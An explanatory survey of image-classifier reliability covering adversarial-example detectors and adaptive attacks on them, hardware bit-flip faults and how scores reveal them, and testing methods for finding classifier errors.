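Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered picture and labelling it correctly are closer in difficulty than one might expect, given that a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

This result applies to a classifier and detector that together meet two requirements. The original picture must pass the detector and get the right label, and every altered version within a distance ε must either get the right label or raise the alarm. We can then use the pair to build a new classifier that never refuses to answer and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

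Given a picture that may have been altered by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it until it finds one that passes the detector, then returns that picture's label. The search must succeed because the original picture is within that range and passes the detector. Any picture the search finds has passed the detector and is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is right by the second requirement. If the requirements hold for only 90% of original pictures, the new classifier is right on at least those 90%.

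The search is infeasible in practice. If ε is 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by up to four levels in either direction. This gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. However, the construction needs no more training pictures than the detector did.

Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. If a paper reports a detector that meets both requirements for 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 16/255, we could in theory build a classifier that is 90% accurate under attack at 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey reached 75.3%, so either the detector is a far larger advance than the paper claims, or the tests missed some attacks. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

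The proof doesn't rule out good detectors. Nothing we know prevents a detector from handling changes twice as large as the best classifier can handle. An efficient detector might also exist where no equally robust classifier is efficient, because the classifier the proof provides would take impossibly long to run. People label these altered pictures correctly, so we have no reason to think that robust classification is impossible in principle. The proof covers only guarantees against every change within the given distance, so it places no limit on detecting ordinary errors or careless attacks.

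### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can make an alarm less useful without changing the label. In the earlier weighted-sum example, an attack at 4/255 left the label correct but lowered the confidence enough to set off an alarm, so a person would waste time checking the picture.

Enough false alarms can also hide real errors. Suppose the classifier from the earlier table of thresholds labels 10,000 pictures a day and the staff can check 1,350 of them, as many as the middle threshold flags. The low threshold flags only 560. Without changing any labels, an attacker lowers the scores of 790 correctly labelled pictures enough that even the low threshold flags them. The low threshold now flags 1,350 pictures, and the middle one flags more than the staff can check. They have to switch to the low threshold, and they miss 225 errors a day instead of 100.

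Trained detectors may give an attacker who knows about them more ways to attack. Bahat and colleagues built a more elaborate version of their detector for ordinary errors, a small network that takes as input the logits for several versions of a picture. They warn that an attacker could fool it into rejecting correctly labelled pictures.

An attacker can also hide existing errors by raising the classifier's confidence. In the weighted-sum example, suppose 100 pictures each get 73.1% confidence, and 73 of the labels are right. If someone changes every value by 2/255 in the direction that favours the current label, the confidence rises to 96.6% and the labels stay the same. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are right. An alarm that flags answers below 90% confidence now accepts all 100, and an operator who trusts the confidence expects about 3 errors when there are still 27.

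Even a mathematical guarantee can give false assurance. Some defences issue a certificate that no change up to a certain size would alter the label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes larger than the certified size but still hard to see. The altered picture gets a wrong label and a new certificate. That certificate can still be valid, because it guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same label, not that the label is right.

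### Recent detectors

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 use much larger models or more of the network's internal layers, and they often perform impressively against attackers who don't know about them. Two of the three below were also tested against some form of adaptive attack.

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, present U-CAN, a detector trained without adversarial examples. It attaches small networks to a classifier's inner layers and trains them on ordinary pictures to bring features of the same class together and push different classes apart. An altered picture should then stand out because, in some layers, its features lie away from those of the class the classifier finally assigns. The best version passes the features from these small networks to an older detector, Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which flags pictures on which the classifier's layers disagree.

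Mizrahi and colleagues measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pictures that are adversarial) with recall R (the share of adversarial pictures that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

U-CAN with DNR averaged 90.1% across three datasets, three classifiers and three attacks, while DNR alone averaged 78.3%. Even a threshold on the top softmax score reached 80.5% to 99.7% on the one transformer tested, but it never exceeded 81.9% on two older convolutional networks and often found almost nothing.

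Under an adaptive attack, the F1 score of U-CAN with DNR fell to 70.0%. That is close to useless if half of the pictures are adversarial, because flagging every picture would then give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. In four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, it scored 66.4% to 66.6%. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score in each test, which an operator can't do without knowing which pictures are adversarial. The attack was designed for another detector that compares features in the inner layers, so one designed for U-CAN might do more damage.

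*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Shield, which also has the vision-language model CLIP label the picture and answers only if CLIP and the classifier agree. The table shows how often AutoAttack at 8/255 failed to produce an accepted wrong answer, counting both correct labels and refusals as successes for the defense.

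| Classifier | Without Multi-Shield | Attacker ignores Multi-Shield | Attacker targets Multi-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects), ordinary training | 0.3% | 97.1% | 71.3% |

The 91.8% in the first row is all refusals, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the classifier from answering would have succeeded. When the attacker targeted both models, Multi-Shield refused only 0.4% of the pictures, because CLIP's prediction usually matched the wrong label.

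On the four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, Multi-Shield prevented an average of 5.7 more mistakes per 100 pictures under the adaptive attack. On unaltered pictures, it also refused 7 to 8 correct answers per 100. An operator who expects few informed attacks might reasonably decide that losing those correct answers outweighs preventing the mistakes.

The 71.3% figure for Caltech-101 may be high because the attack was weak. An attack on the classifier alone cut its accuracy to 0.3%, but the attack on both models cut it only to 67.1%. Fooling both models at once may be harder, or the search may have got stuck, so 71.3% is best read as an upper limit.

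Multi-Shield still did better than DNR on its own when the attacker targeted the detector. On samples from the CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, Multi-Shield prevented 20.2% of accepted mistakes under this attack, while DNR prevented none. When the attacker ignored the detector, DNR prevented 96.1% and Multi-Shield 91.9%, so a developer who tested only with uninformed attackers would have chosen DNR.

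*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents A4D, a detector published at the computer-vision conference ECCV 2026. A4D uses CLIP to measure how closely a picture matches ten descriptions of tampering, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", rather than to name the object. The detection score is the combination of these ten measurements that varies most across 200 ordinary pictures. A4D needs no access to the classifier.

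The detector's average AUROC over seven attacks ranged from 85.0% to 93.3%, depending on the classifier. It did best on attacks whose changes look like random noise, reaching up to 99.8%. It reached only 62.8% to 86.3% on DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, probably because the changes these attacks make tend to follow the edges of objects and look less like noise.

Krakover and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack, but they chose the descriptions by how well each one worked on a validation set. The choice mattered, since "A noisy image" seemed suitable but hardly separated altered pictures from ordinary ones. They also chose how to combine the ten numbers by comparing several ways on adversarial pictures made for one classifier, and the results they report for that classifier are the same ones they used to choose.

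All seven attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker also targeted CLIP. When Villani and colleagues attacked either of Multi-Shield's two CLIP models directly, that model's accuracy fell to zero.

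## Can scores expose damaged weights or faulty hardware?

Scores don't reliably expose hardware damage, even though a flipped bit or a broken circuit can't adapt to a detector as an attacker can. Many flipped bits change the logits too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between pictures, and some of the worst damage produces a score of 100%.

Some flipped bits are masked because the label doesn't change, while others cause silent data corruption and can give the user a wrong label without warning. Engineers measure how often each happens by fault injection. They deliberately damage a working classifier, usually in simulation, and check what changes.

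### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many classifiers store each weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight exponent bits set the scale, and 23 fraction bits give the digits. If the sign bit is s, the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, the weight is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{2^{23}}\right)$$

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and F is 0. The table shows what happens if one of its bits flips.

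| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Flipping the same bit can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the number. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies 0.5 by 2¹²⁸, but it turns 4 into practically zero, because that bit was already 1. It turns 0, a common output of ReLU, into 2, and it turns 1.5 into the special code for "not a number".

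Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this dependence to test networks with fewer injections. For each layer and each bit position, their method sorts the stored numbers into intervals within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. It then flips bits in a sample from each interval and records how often the label changes. If interval k contains a share W_k of the numbers and flips there change the label at a rate p_k, the overall failure rate is

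$$p = \sum_k W_k\,p_k$$

Suppose 90% of a layer's numbers lie in an interval where 0.1% of flips change the label, and 10% lie in an interval where 20% do. The overall rate is 2.09%, and nearly all of it comes from the second interval.

Bires and colleagues checked the method on ResNet8, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, against an exhaustive test of 9.4 million bit flips in the layers' outputs. The method needed only 34,934 flips to estimate the failure rates to within one percentage point. The top exponent bit and the earliest layers were the most vulnerable. The reduction in flips was even larger for vision transformers. For DeiT-Small, the method needed about 24,000 flips, compared with 1.7 million for an earlier sampling method.

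### Where internal errors disappear

Several steps between a damaged weight and the label can remove the error. If a sum should be −3 and damage makes it −1, ReLU outputs zero either way. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a block, so if the block holds 5, 2, 1 and 0, damage that raises the 2 to 4 has no effect.

Rounding removes many of the smallest errors, so the scores don't show them. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. If a weight of 0.5 is damaged and becomes 0.50000006, multiplying it by a pixel value of 1 and adding the product to 4 still gives 4.5. Small devices often store values as 8-bit whole numbers, which round much more coarsely. With a step of 0.1, both 0.62 and 0.64 are stored as 6 steps.

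A user who sees only labels can miss even large errors in the logits, because the label changes only when a different logit becomes the largest. If damage changes the logits for a cat picture from 4, 2 and 1 to 3.5, 2.3 and 1, the label is still "cat", but the top softmax value falls from 84.4% to 72.3%.

Even an enormous error in a weight can be masked. If a weight of −0.5 becomes −1.7 × 10³⁸ and multiplies a positive value, the sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU outputs zero, which only switches off one filter at that position. But if a weight of 0.5 in the last layer connects a feature with a value of 1 to the "truck" logit, flipping the weight's top exponent bit raises that logit to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and softmax gives "truck" exactly 100%. An alarm for low confidence would miss this error, but an upper limit on the logits, like the one Ozbulak and colleagues used against attacks, would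 catch it. If the logit overflows to infinity, softmax can return "not a number" (NaN). Checking whether NaN is below 0.9 always returns false, so a carelessly written alarm would miss this error too.

### How often does the label survive?

In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in the output of a randomly chosen layer. They tested 30 networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a collection of traffic signs, with 3,000 flips on pictures that each network had labelled correctly and 3,000 on pictures it had mislabelled. Depending on the network, 96.1% to 99.4% of the flips left the label unchanged, and the rate was about the same for wrong labels as for right ones.

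Laskar and colleagues also asked whether hardware faults cause worse mistakes than the network's own inaccuracy. They called a mistake safety-critical if it would probably make a self-driving car react wrongly. A car that mistakes a bus for a cab will probably still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross. Of the labels that a flipped bit changed, 26% were safety-critical on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-100, which were 4.1 and 2.3 times the shares among the networks' own mistakes.

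This comparison covers only mistakes, and the networks made far more of them without any fault. A typical ImageNet network in the study mislabelled about 24% of pictures. If about 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, as the ratio of 4.1 implies, they affected 1.5% of all pictures. A flipped bit changed about 1.5% of labels, and 26% of those changes were safety-critical, or 0.4% of runs. Even if a bit flipped in every run, this network's own inaccuracy would cause more safety-critical mistakes than the flips. The shares for single networks are also uncertain, because 3,000 flips typically changed only about 45 labels.

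Laskar and colleagues studied transient faults, which affect a single run. A flipped bit in a stored weight is worse because it remains in place for every image classified afterward.

### A device that keeps giving wrong answers

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, damaged a real device rather than simulating the damage. The stick is a small USB accelerator that runs image classifiers. They removed its case, held a one-millimetre-wide coil just above the chip and sent a single electromagnetic pulse one second before or after the classifier started work. In each trial, the device then had to label 512 ImageNet pictures.

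| Network and time of pulse | Accuracy within 1 point of normal | Small loss | Collapse | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during | 57.0% | 0.4% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-18, before | 68.4% | 0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50, during | 47.7% | 2.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50, before | 53.9% | 0% | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| VGG-11, during | 25.0% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 40.2% |
| VGG-11, before | 35.5% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 11.7% |

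Each row gives shares of 256 trials. A timer can detect a device that stops responding. In a collapse, however, the device kept returning labels and scores without reporting an error, even though its accuracy fell from 71–78% to less than 5%. It stayed in this state until the researchers reloaded the model. A pulse could cause a collapse even while the device was idle, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough.

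Kučerák and colleagues had searched for a spot where pulses often caused faults without stopping the device, so their collapse rates of 18% to 31% don't predict how often collapse happens in normal use. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random positions before the classifier started, only three caused a clear collapse. They also tested only one device.

In 12 of the 22 ResNet-50 collapses with recorded logits, some logits reached the device's numerical limits of about ±1,023.5, and every picture got the same label. Checking whether any logit exceeds a set threshold would detect this easily, since ResNet-50's logits normally lie between about −10 and 30. Checking the top softmax value might not. In one example, 41 classes had logits near the device's upper limit. If all 41 tied exactly, each would get a softmax value of 2.4%, but if one led the other 40 by 10, it would get 99.8%.

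In the other ten collapses, the logits stayed in their normal range, even though the classifier agreed with the undamaged version on only about 23% of pictures. In the example the researchers show, the largest logit was only slightly above many others, so an alarm for small margins might have flagged that answer. An operator could also notice the problem by counting labels over many pictures, because the most common label rose from 0.4% of answers to about 8%.

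### What a small margin reveals on a live picture

Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, tested whether engineers can detect damaged weights while a classifier is in use. They injected 4,160 permanent faults, one at a time, into the weights of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The damaged networks gave the same label as the undamaged one about 98% of the time. On a set of 2,000 pictures, about 645 of the faults changed at least one label, so roughly 85% were masked on every picture.

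Their first check adds up all the values that a convolutional layer outputs and raises an alarm if the total is more than six standard deviations above its usual mean. It caught 98.5% of the labels that faults had changed, mostly after flips of the top exponent bit.

The remaining faults left the layer totals looking normal and changed labels only on pictures with small margins. This makes sense because a small shift in the logits can reverse a narrow lead but not a wide one. Turco and colleagues therefore set a second alarm for small margins. It went off for 5.5% of pictures on damaged networks and 5.525% on undamaged ones, so it gave practically no evidence of damage. A small margin means a fault could easily change the answer, whether or not there is one.

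Turco and colleagues use this alarm only to decide when to run a test. When the margin is small, the system classifies a few pictures stored with their correct outputs and reports a fault if any label differs from the stored one. The researchers chose these pictures one at a time, each time adding the one whose label changed under the most faults not yet covered.

| Stored pictures | Changed labels caught | Harmful faults caught |
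|---|---|---|
| 0 (layer totals only) | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

The layer totals caught nearly all the changed labels but only a sixth of the harmful faults, because a few faults change almost every label and most of the others change very few. An operator who measured only the share of changed labels caught would see little reason to add stored pictures. The classifier runs on every stored picture after each alarm, so 21 stored pictures add about 1.2 classifications per ordinary picture, while five add 0.28.

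### Comparing scores with a stored reference

Engineers can check a device by running it on a stored test picture and comparing the scores, as well as the label, with earlier results. For example, they might record logits of 4, 2 and 1 before the device goes into service. If it later outputs 3.5, 2.3 and 1 for the same picture, something in the computation has changed, even though the label is still "cat". On a live picture, logits of 3.5, 2.3 and 1 would not reveal a fault, because an undamaged classifier could produce them for a slightly blurred cat.

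The reference comes from the classifier itself, so this comparison can't reveal a rule that the network learned wrongly in training.

Kučerák and colleagues recommend checking reference pictures regularly, but warn that a check detects only damage that affects the outputs it compares. Some pulses on their device permanently changed only one or two labels out of 512. If damage changes two labels in 512, a random set of ten reference pictures has only about a 4% chance of including an affected one. Comparing logits instead of labels can detect more damage.

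An ordinary picture can be a poor test for damage even when engineers compare scores. If damage cuts the margin between the top two logits from 30 to 10, the displayed confidence is still 100.0%. A picture with nearly equal scores is much more sensitive. For example, if the logits for cat and dog are 1.00 and 0.98, raising the dog logit by 0.05 changes the label.

Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024), in *AI Eye Charts*, survey ways to choose or generate such pictures. One method they describe, from *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators* (2020), is for concurrent testing, or testing during normal operation. It selects 50 training pictures with nearly equal scores and generates ten more that should get nearly equal scores from the undamaged network but a very high score for one class from a damaged copy. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the 60 pictures detected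 more than 94% of damaged networks by every measure except a change in the top label.

*RRAMedy* (2019), also in the survey, uses adversarial examples as test pictures. The researchers expected pictures made from the gradient of the loss to be unusually sensitive to changes in the weights too. Using these pictures and a criterion based on a 3% change in the scores, they detected 99% to 100% of damaged copies of three small networks.

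Other methods use small test sets. One selects the training pictures whose loss changed most during training. On networks including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it detected all simulated permanent faults with as few as 64 pictures. Another generates a single picture and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's current scores for it and the stored ones. On six ImageNet networks, this method almost always detected at least 99% of simulated damaged devices.

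These high rates partly reflect how much damage the researchers simulated. In one experiment that Porsia and colleagues describe, 30 generated pictures detected 40% of faults when 0.025% of a small network's weights were damaged, and 100% when 0.4% were. Detection also depends on which bits are faulty. Ten or eleven pictures covered 90% of simulated faults in the sign and exponent bits of an accelerator's results, but another test on the same kind of accelerator covered 30% of faults in the fraction bits.

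### Pictures that test a circuit

Engineers can also use a test picture to feed particular numbers to a circuit. Suppose the wire that carries the fours place of a multiplier's binary output is stuck at 0. The multiplier still computes 2 × 1 correctly, because 2 has a 0 in that place, so an engineer who tests only that product will miss the fault. Testing 2 × 3 would reveal it, because the multiplier would give 2 instead of 6.

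Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, chose pixel values to expose faults like this one in the multipliers of a graphics processor. The weights of the first convolutional layer are fixed, so they looked for input values that would reveal as many stuck wires as possible when multiplied by those weights. They then placed these values in the pictures so that all 128 multipliers would receive them.

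For a ResNet-20, six pictures covered 94.7% of the stuck-wire faults in a simulated multiplier. Six ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures covered about 84.6%, six random ones about 85.0%, and six checkerboards about 81.3%. The complete test takes 0.35 milliseconds and needs 467 kilobytes of storage.

These figures don't show how many faults would change the classifier's scores. Ruospo and colleagues compared the first layer's output with a stored copy, because later layers can mask the errors.

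In *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to the final output. They put test values for a multiplier into a random picture, then adjusted the other pixels until a small digit classifier gave all ten classes a score of about 10%. They simulated 551 stuck-wire faults and compared this picture with several others.

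| Test picture | Label changed | Top score changed by at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Test values, nearly equal scores | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary digit | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| Ordinary digit with a small margin | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Test values repeated over the whole picture | 90.4% | 89.1% |

With the ordinary digit as input, 47 of the 551 faults left the top score nearly unchanged, compared with 17 for the generated picture. The generated picture's advantage in labels was much smaller, at six faults. The picture filled with test values did worst, although those values were meant to reveal every fault that 8-bit multiplications can reveal. Porsia and colleagues explain that an error in the first layer can be too small to change the final scores much.

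Each of the four pictures exposed most of the faults, whereas most flips in the study by Laskar and colleagues were masked. The faults here were easier to detect because this device sends every multiplication through the same broken circuit, while a flip corrupts one number once. The classifier's first layer alone needs 117,600 multiplications.

### Checking the weights directly

Engineers don't have to rely on scores to detect faults in memory. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the last fraction bit of each weight as a check. Before the network is put into use, that bit is set so that the weight contains an even number of ones. A weight of 0.5 already has six, so it needs no change. If any one bit flips, the count becomes odd, and the program replaces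 the weight with zero. The researchers also call this replacement "masking", although here it is a deliberate repair. It usually does little harm because most weights in these networks are close to zero.

The tests covered three kinds of vision transformer, each in three sizes, on CIFAR-10. Without protection, accuracy collapsed abruptly as more bits flipped, mainly because of flips in the exponent. With the check, the networks remained reliable until about one bit in 100,000 had flipped. The tests left out the top exponent bit, so they don't measure the damage from the most harmful flips.

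Larger networks were more vulnerable, which Baradaran and colleagues attribute to errors spreading through the network. Larger networks may also be more vulnerable because they have more flipped bits at the same error rate. If one bit in ten million flips, the largest Swin transformer, with 88 million weights, has about 280 flipped bits, and a network a tenth of that size has about 28.

The parity check detects bit flips that would never affect a label or a score, such as a change from 0.5 to 0.50000006. But it misses two flips in the same weight, because the number of ones is then even again. It also can't detect a broken multiplier, which leaves the stored weights intact. A test picture can reveal that fault because it passes through the same multiplier as every live picture.

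## How can testing find masked faults, and how can it miss them?

An engineer can test for a broken multiplier with almost any picture, because an undamaged copy of the classifier supplies the correct output. A tester who suspects that the classifier has learned a wrong rule has no such copy, so each new test picture needs a correct label from another source. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that supplies the right answer. Confidence scores can help a tester choose which pictures to send to people for labelling, but labelling still takes time, and choosing by score tends to miss confident errors.

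*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* describes the usual ways to get test pictures with known labels. Testers can set aside some labelled pictures, but those have the same mix of objects and backgrounds as the training pictures. They can also alter a labelled picture too slightly to change its label, or apply a fixed effect such as fog or lower contrast.

Tests that stay this close to a labelled picture miss many faults. In the cow and camel example, the faulty rule s + 4b gives a cow on grass log-odds of 5. If a test may move each measurement by at most 0.1, the log-odds never fall below 4.5, so every test passes. If s stays the same, the label changes only when b drops below −0.25, so the tester has to move the background more than halfway from grass to sand.

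### Generating pictures to expose a shortcut

A generative model can make larger changes that still preserve the class. The 2021 paper used BigGAN, a network that generates an image from random numbers and the name of an ImageNet class. The tester chooses the class, so they know the image's label.

A search program then adjusts the values in the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control large features such as an object's position. It follows the gradient until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label by a set margin. A limit on the total adjustment is meant to keep the class recognisable. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people judged that about 80% of such pictures still showed the original class, so perhaps one failed test in five is a false alarm.

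To find out whether these pictures expose shortcuts, the researchers made eight faulty networks by retraining each one on a few hundred pictures in which an irrelevant feature distinguished two classes. They used separate pictures to check that each network had learned the bias. They then generated 100 tests in each direction between the two classes and recorded how often the irrelevant feature had visibly changed. For example, they counted how often the sky became cloudier when a "palace" turned into a "castle".

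| Rule the researchers injected | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if snow, husky if grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if strong colours, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
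| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves, lemon if none | 69% | 11% |

A tester looking through all 200 pictures for one network would probably notice even the weaker patterns if they knew what to look for. The low figures may be partly due to the generator's limits, since it could remove leaves from around an orange but probably couldn't draw a lemon surrounded by leaves. The researchers judged the pictures themselves. The table also has no matching percentages for networks without an injected fault, so some of the colour changes between alps and volcanoes, for instance, might have appeared without the fault.

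The paper puts the detection rate of existing methods at 0%, based on an argument rather than a measurement. Small-change attacks on ImageNet typically stay within 16/255 per value or a Euclidean distance of 3, which is too small a change to replace snow with grass. All 1,000 generated tests that the researchers measured exceeded both limits. A small attack could still change the label from "wolf" to "husky", but the picture would look the same, so the tester would have no evidence that snow was responsible.

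The method also produced at least 200 confident errors for every pair of classes on EfficientNet-B4, which had no injected fault and was one of the most accurate ImageNet networks of its time. This time no single visible feature explained the errors. The researchers then ran both kinds of test on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to see whether small-change attacks exploit the same weaknesses. The networks labelled 53% and 56% of the small-change tests correctly, but only 24% and 27% of the generated ones.

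False alarms explain part of that difference. If a fifth of the generated pictures no longer showed their class, that alone would lower accuracy from 56% to about 45%, which is still well above 27%. The evidence is weaker for tests made against an ordinary ResNet-50, where accuracies were 32% and 36% on small-change tests and 22% and 25% on generated ones. False alarms could explain most of those drops.

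### Comparing classes without any labels

A tester can avoid the need for correct labels by examining how the network treats whole classes. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, present DeepInspect, a tool for a customer who has a finished network and many unlabelled pictures. It groups the pictures by the label that the network gives them. For each group, it calculates how often each neuron's output exceeds 0.5, and then measures the distance between two classes a and b over all n neurons:

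$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(P(N_i \mid a) - P(N_i \mid b)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a network has three neurons, which are active for 90%, 20% and 50% of cats, 80%, 30% and 50% of dogs, and 10%, 90% and 40% of trucks. The distance between these rates is 0.14 for cats and dogs and 1.07 for cats and trucks, so the network is more likely to confuse cats with dogs than with trucks. By default, DeepInspect reports every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean.

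The same distances can indicate bias, meaning that the network treats two classes differently when a third is present. If the third class is at distance d₁ from one of the two classes and d₂ from the other, DeepInspect calculates

$$\frac{|d_1 - d_2|}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and averages the result over all possible third classes. In one network that labelled people and activities, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled a man with a baby as a woman.

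To check the reports, the researchers used correct labels to find the pairs of classes that each network confused unusually often. The table shows the results for four of the eight networks. Precision and recall here count pairs of classes, not pictures. COCO and imSitu pictures can have several labels, so confusion there includes reporting a computer mouse when the picture shows only a keyboard.

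| Dataset | Precision, default | Recall, default | Precision, closest 1% of pairs | Recall, closest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 35.0% | 77.5% | 100% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet | 5.4% | 61.7% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| imSitu | 45.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | 10.7% |

The paper's summary gives an average precision of 72.6% for confusion and 66.8% for bias. Both averages cover only the closest or most biased 1% of pairs, a cutoff at which the tool misses most of the problems. At the default setting on ImageNet, it reported 73,971 pairs, of which 4,014 were truly confused. That proportion is about four times what random choice would give, but the list is too long to inspect in full. Among the closest 1% of ImageNet pairs, a simpler method that compared only the weights of the last layer did better than the tool, with a precision of 31.9%.

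"Truly confused" is also relative here, since it means more than one standard deviation above that network's own average. A very accurate network would still have such pairs, even if it rarely mixed them up.

DeepInspect can't compare groups within a class. Tian, Zhong and colleagues give the example of black and brown cows, which the tool can't compare if the network has a single label for both. For the same reason, it wouldn't distinguish cows on grass from cows on sand.

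### Combining ordinary changes

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause an error together. Suppose a classifier labels a traffic sign correctly, scoring the correct class 5 points above the runner-up, and blur and darkness each lower that margin by 3. Under either change alone, the margin is 2 and the label is still right, so a test that compares only labels doesn't detect the drop. Together, the changes lower the margin by 6, so the correct class trails by 1 and the label is wrong.

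Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Three kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and zoom, with six levels each (counting "none"), give 6³ = 216 combinations. With a test set of 10,000 pictures, the classifier has to run 2.16 million times. A fourth kind of change with six levels raises the number of combinations to 1,296.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the rest. Because changes can interact, it makes these predictions by training a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies would be enough. A classifier that is right on 90% of pictures after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third would then be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, after all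 three. TestifAI needs 91 of the 216 tests for three kinds of change and 171 of the 1,296 for four. It also stops a test early once the measured accuracy settles.

The researchers tried this on four image tasks and one language task and compared the predictions with the full set of results. They report an average error below 7% over groups of tests, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. More than 90% of predictions for individual combinations were within ten percentage points of the actual result, but that count includes the 91 combinations used for training. The group in which all three changes are at level 3 or above is a harder check, because none of those tests were used to train the random forest. The largest error for that group was 10.9 points. Predictions were less reliable for handwritten digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks.

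These predictions help a developer find conditions in which accuracy drops sharply, such as dark, blurry images. They don't identify which images the classifier will get wrong, and they cover only the changes the tester selected. A classifier that relies on grass could do well on every combination of blur, brightness and zoom, because none of them removes the grass.

### What a count of errors leaves out

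Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) argue in *See the Forest, not Trees* that the number of errors found, often used to judge a testing method, can be misleading. This is because even a small region of possible pictures that the network gets wrong contains countless errors. A method can keep collecting slightly different pictures from that region and never look elsewhere.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with far more kinds of image change than earlier studies, which had usually used fewer than ten. They combined 44 existing changes, such as rotation and snow, with 1,944 derived from generative models, such as opening an animal's mouth. They kept only changes that could cause at least one error in the network under test. They then gave several testing methods between 10 and 1,000 of these changes and counted the errors each method found in eight networks.

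Using more kinds of change did not produce more errors. For methods that generate many altered pictures and then choose which to run, the number of errors had no significant correlation with how many kinds of change were used. For methods that build each new picture on earlier ones, the number of errors fell at first as more kinds were used, then levelled off. A tester who used a few kinds of change could therefore report as many errors as one who used hundreds, while missing most of the ways the network fails.

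More time helped the methods little. After 10,000 attempts, they were still producing errors but had nearly stopped finding new kinds of change that caused them. Yuan and colleagues proposed dropping each change once it has caused an error and trying another. With this rule, the methods in most cases found every harmful change in fewer than two attempts per change.

The count also affects repairs, because developers often retrain a network on the errors they have found. In these experiments, retraining lowered the average loss but considerably raised the loss for about 30% of the changes, mostly those that had contributed few errors. A higher loss doesn't always mean more mistakes, so the researchers also applied each change at random and measured how often the label became wrong. For the most harmful change, this failure rate averaged 81.2% over the eight networks before retraining and 93.0%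 afterwards. When they gave every kind of change equal weight during retraining, the rate fell to 62.3%.

Counting the kinds of change that cause errors also has a weakness, because a change that causes an error once in a thousand pictures counts as much as one that nearly always does. A user would care far more about the second.

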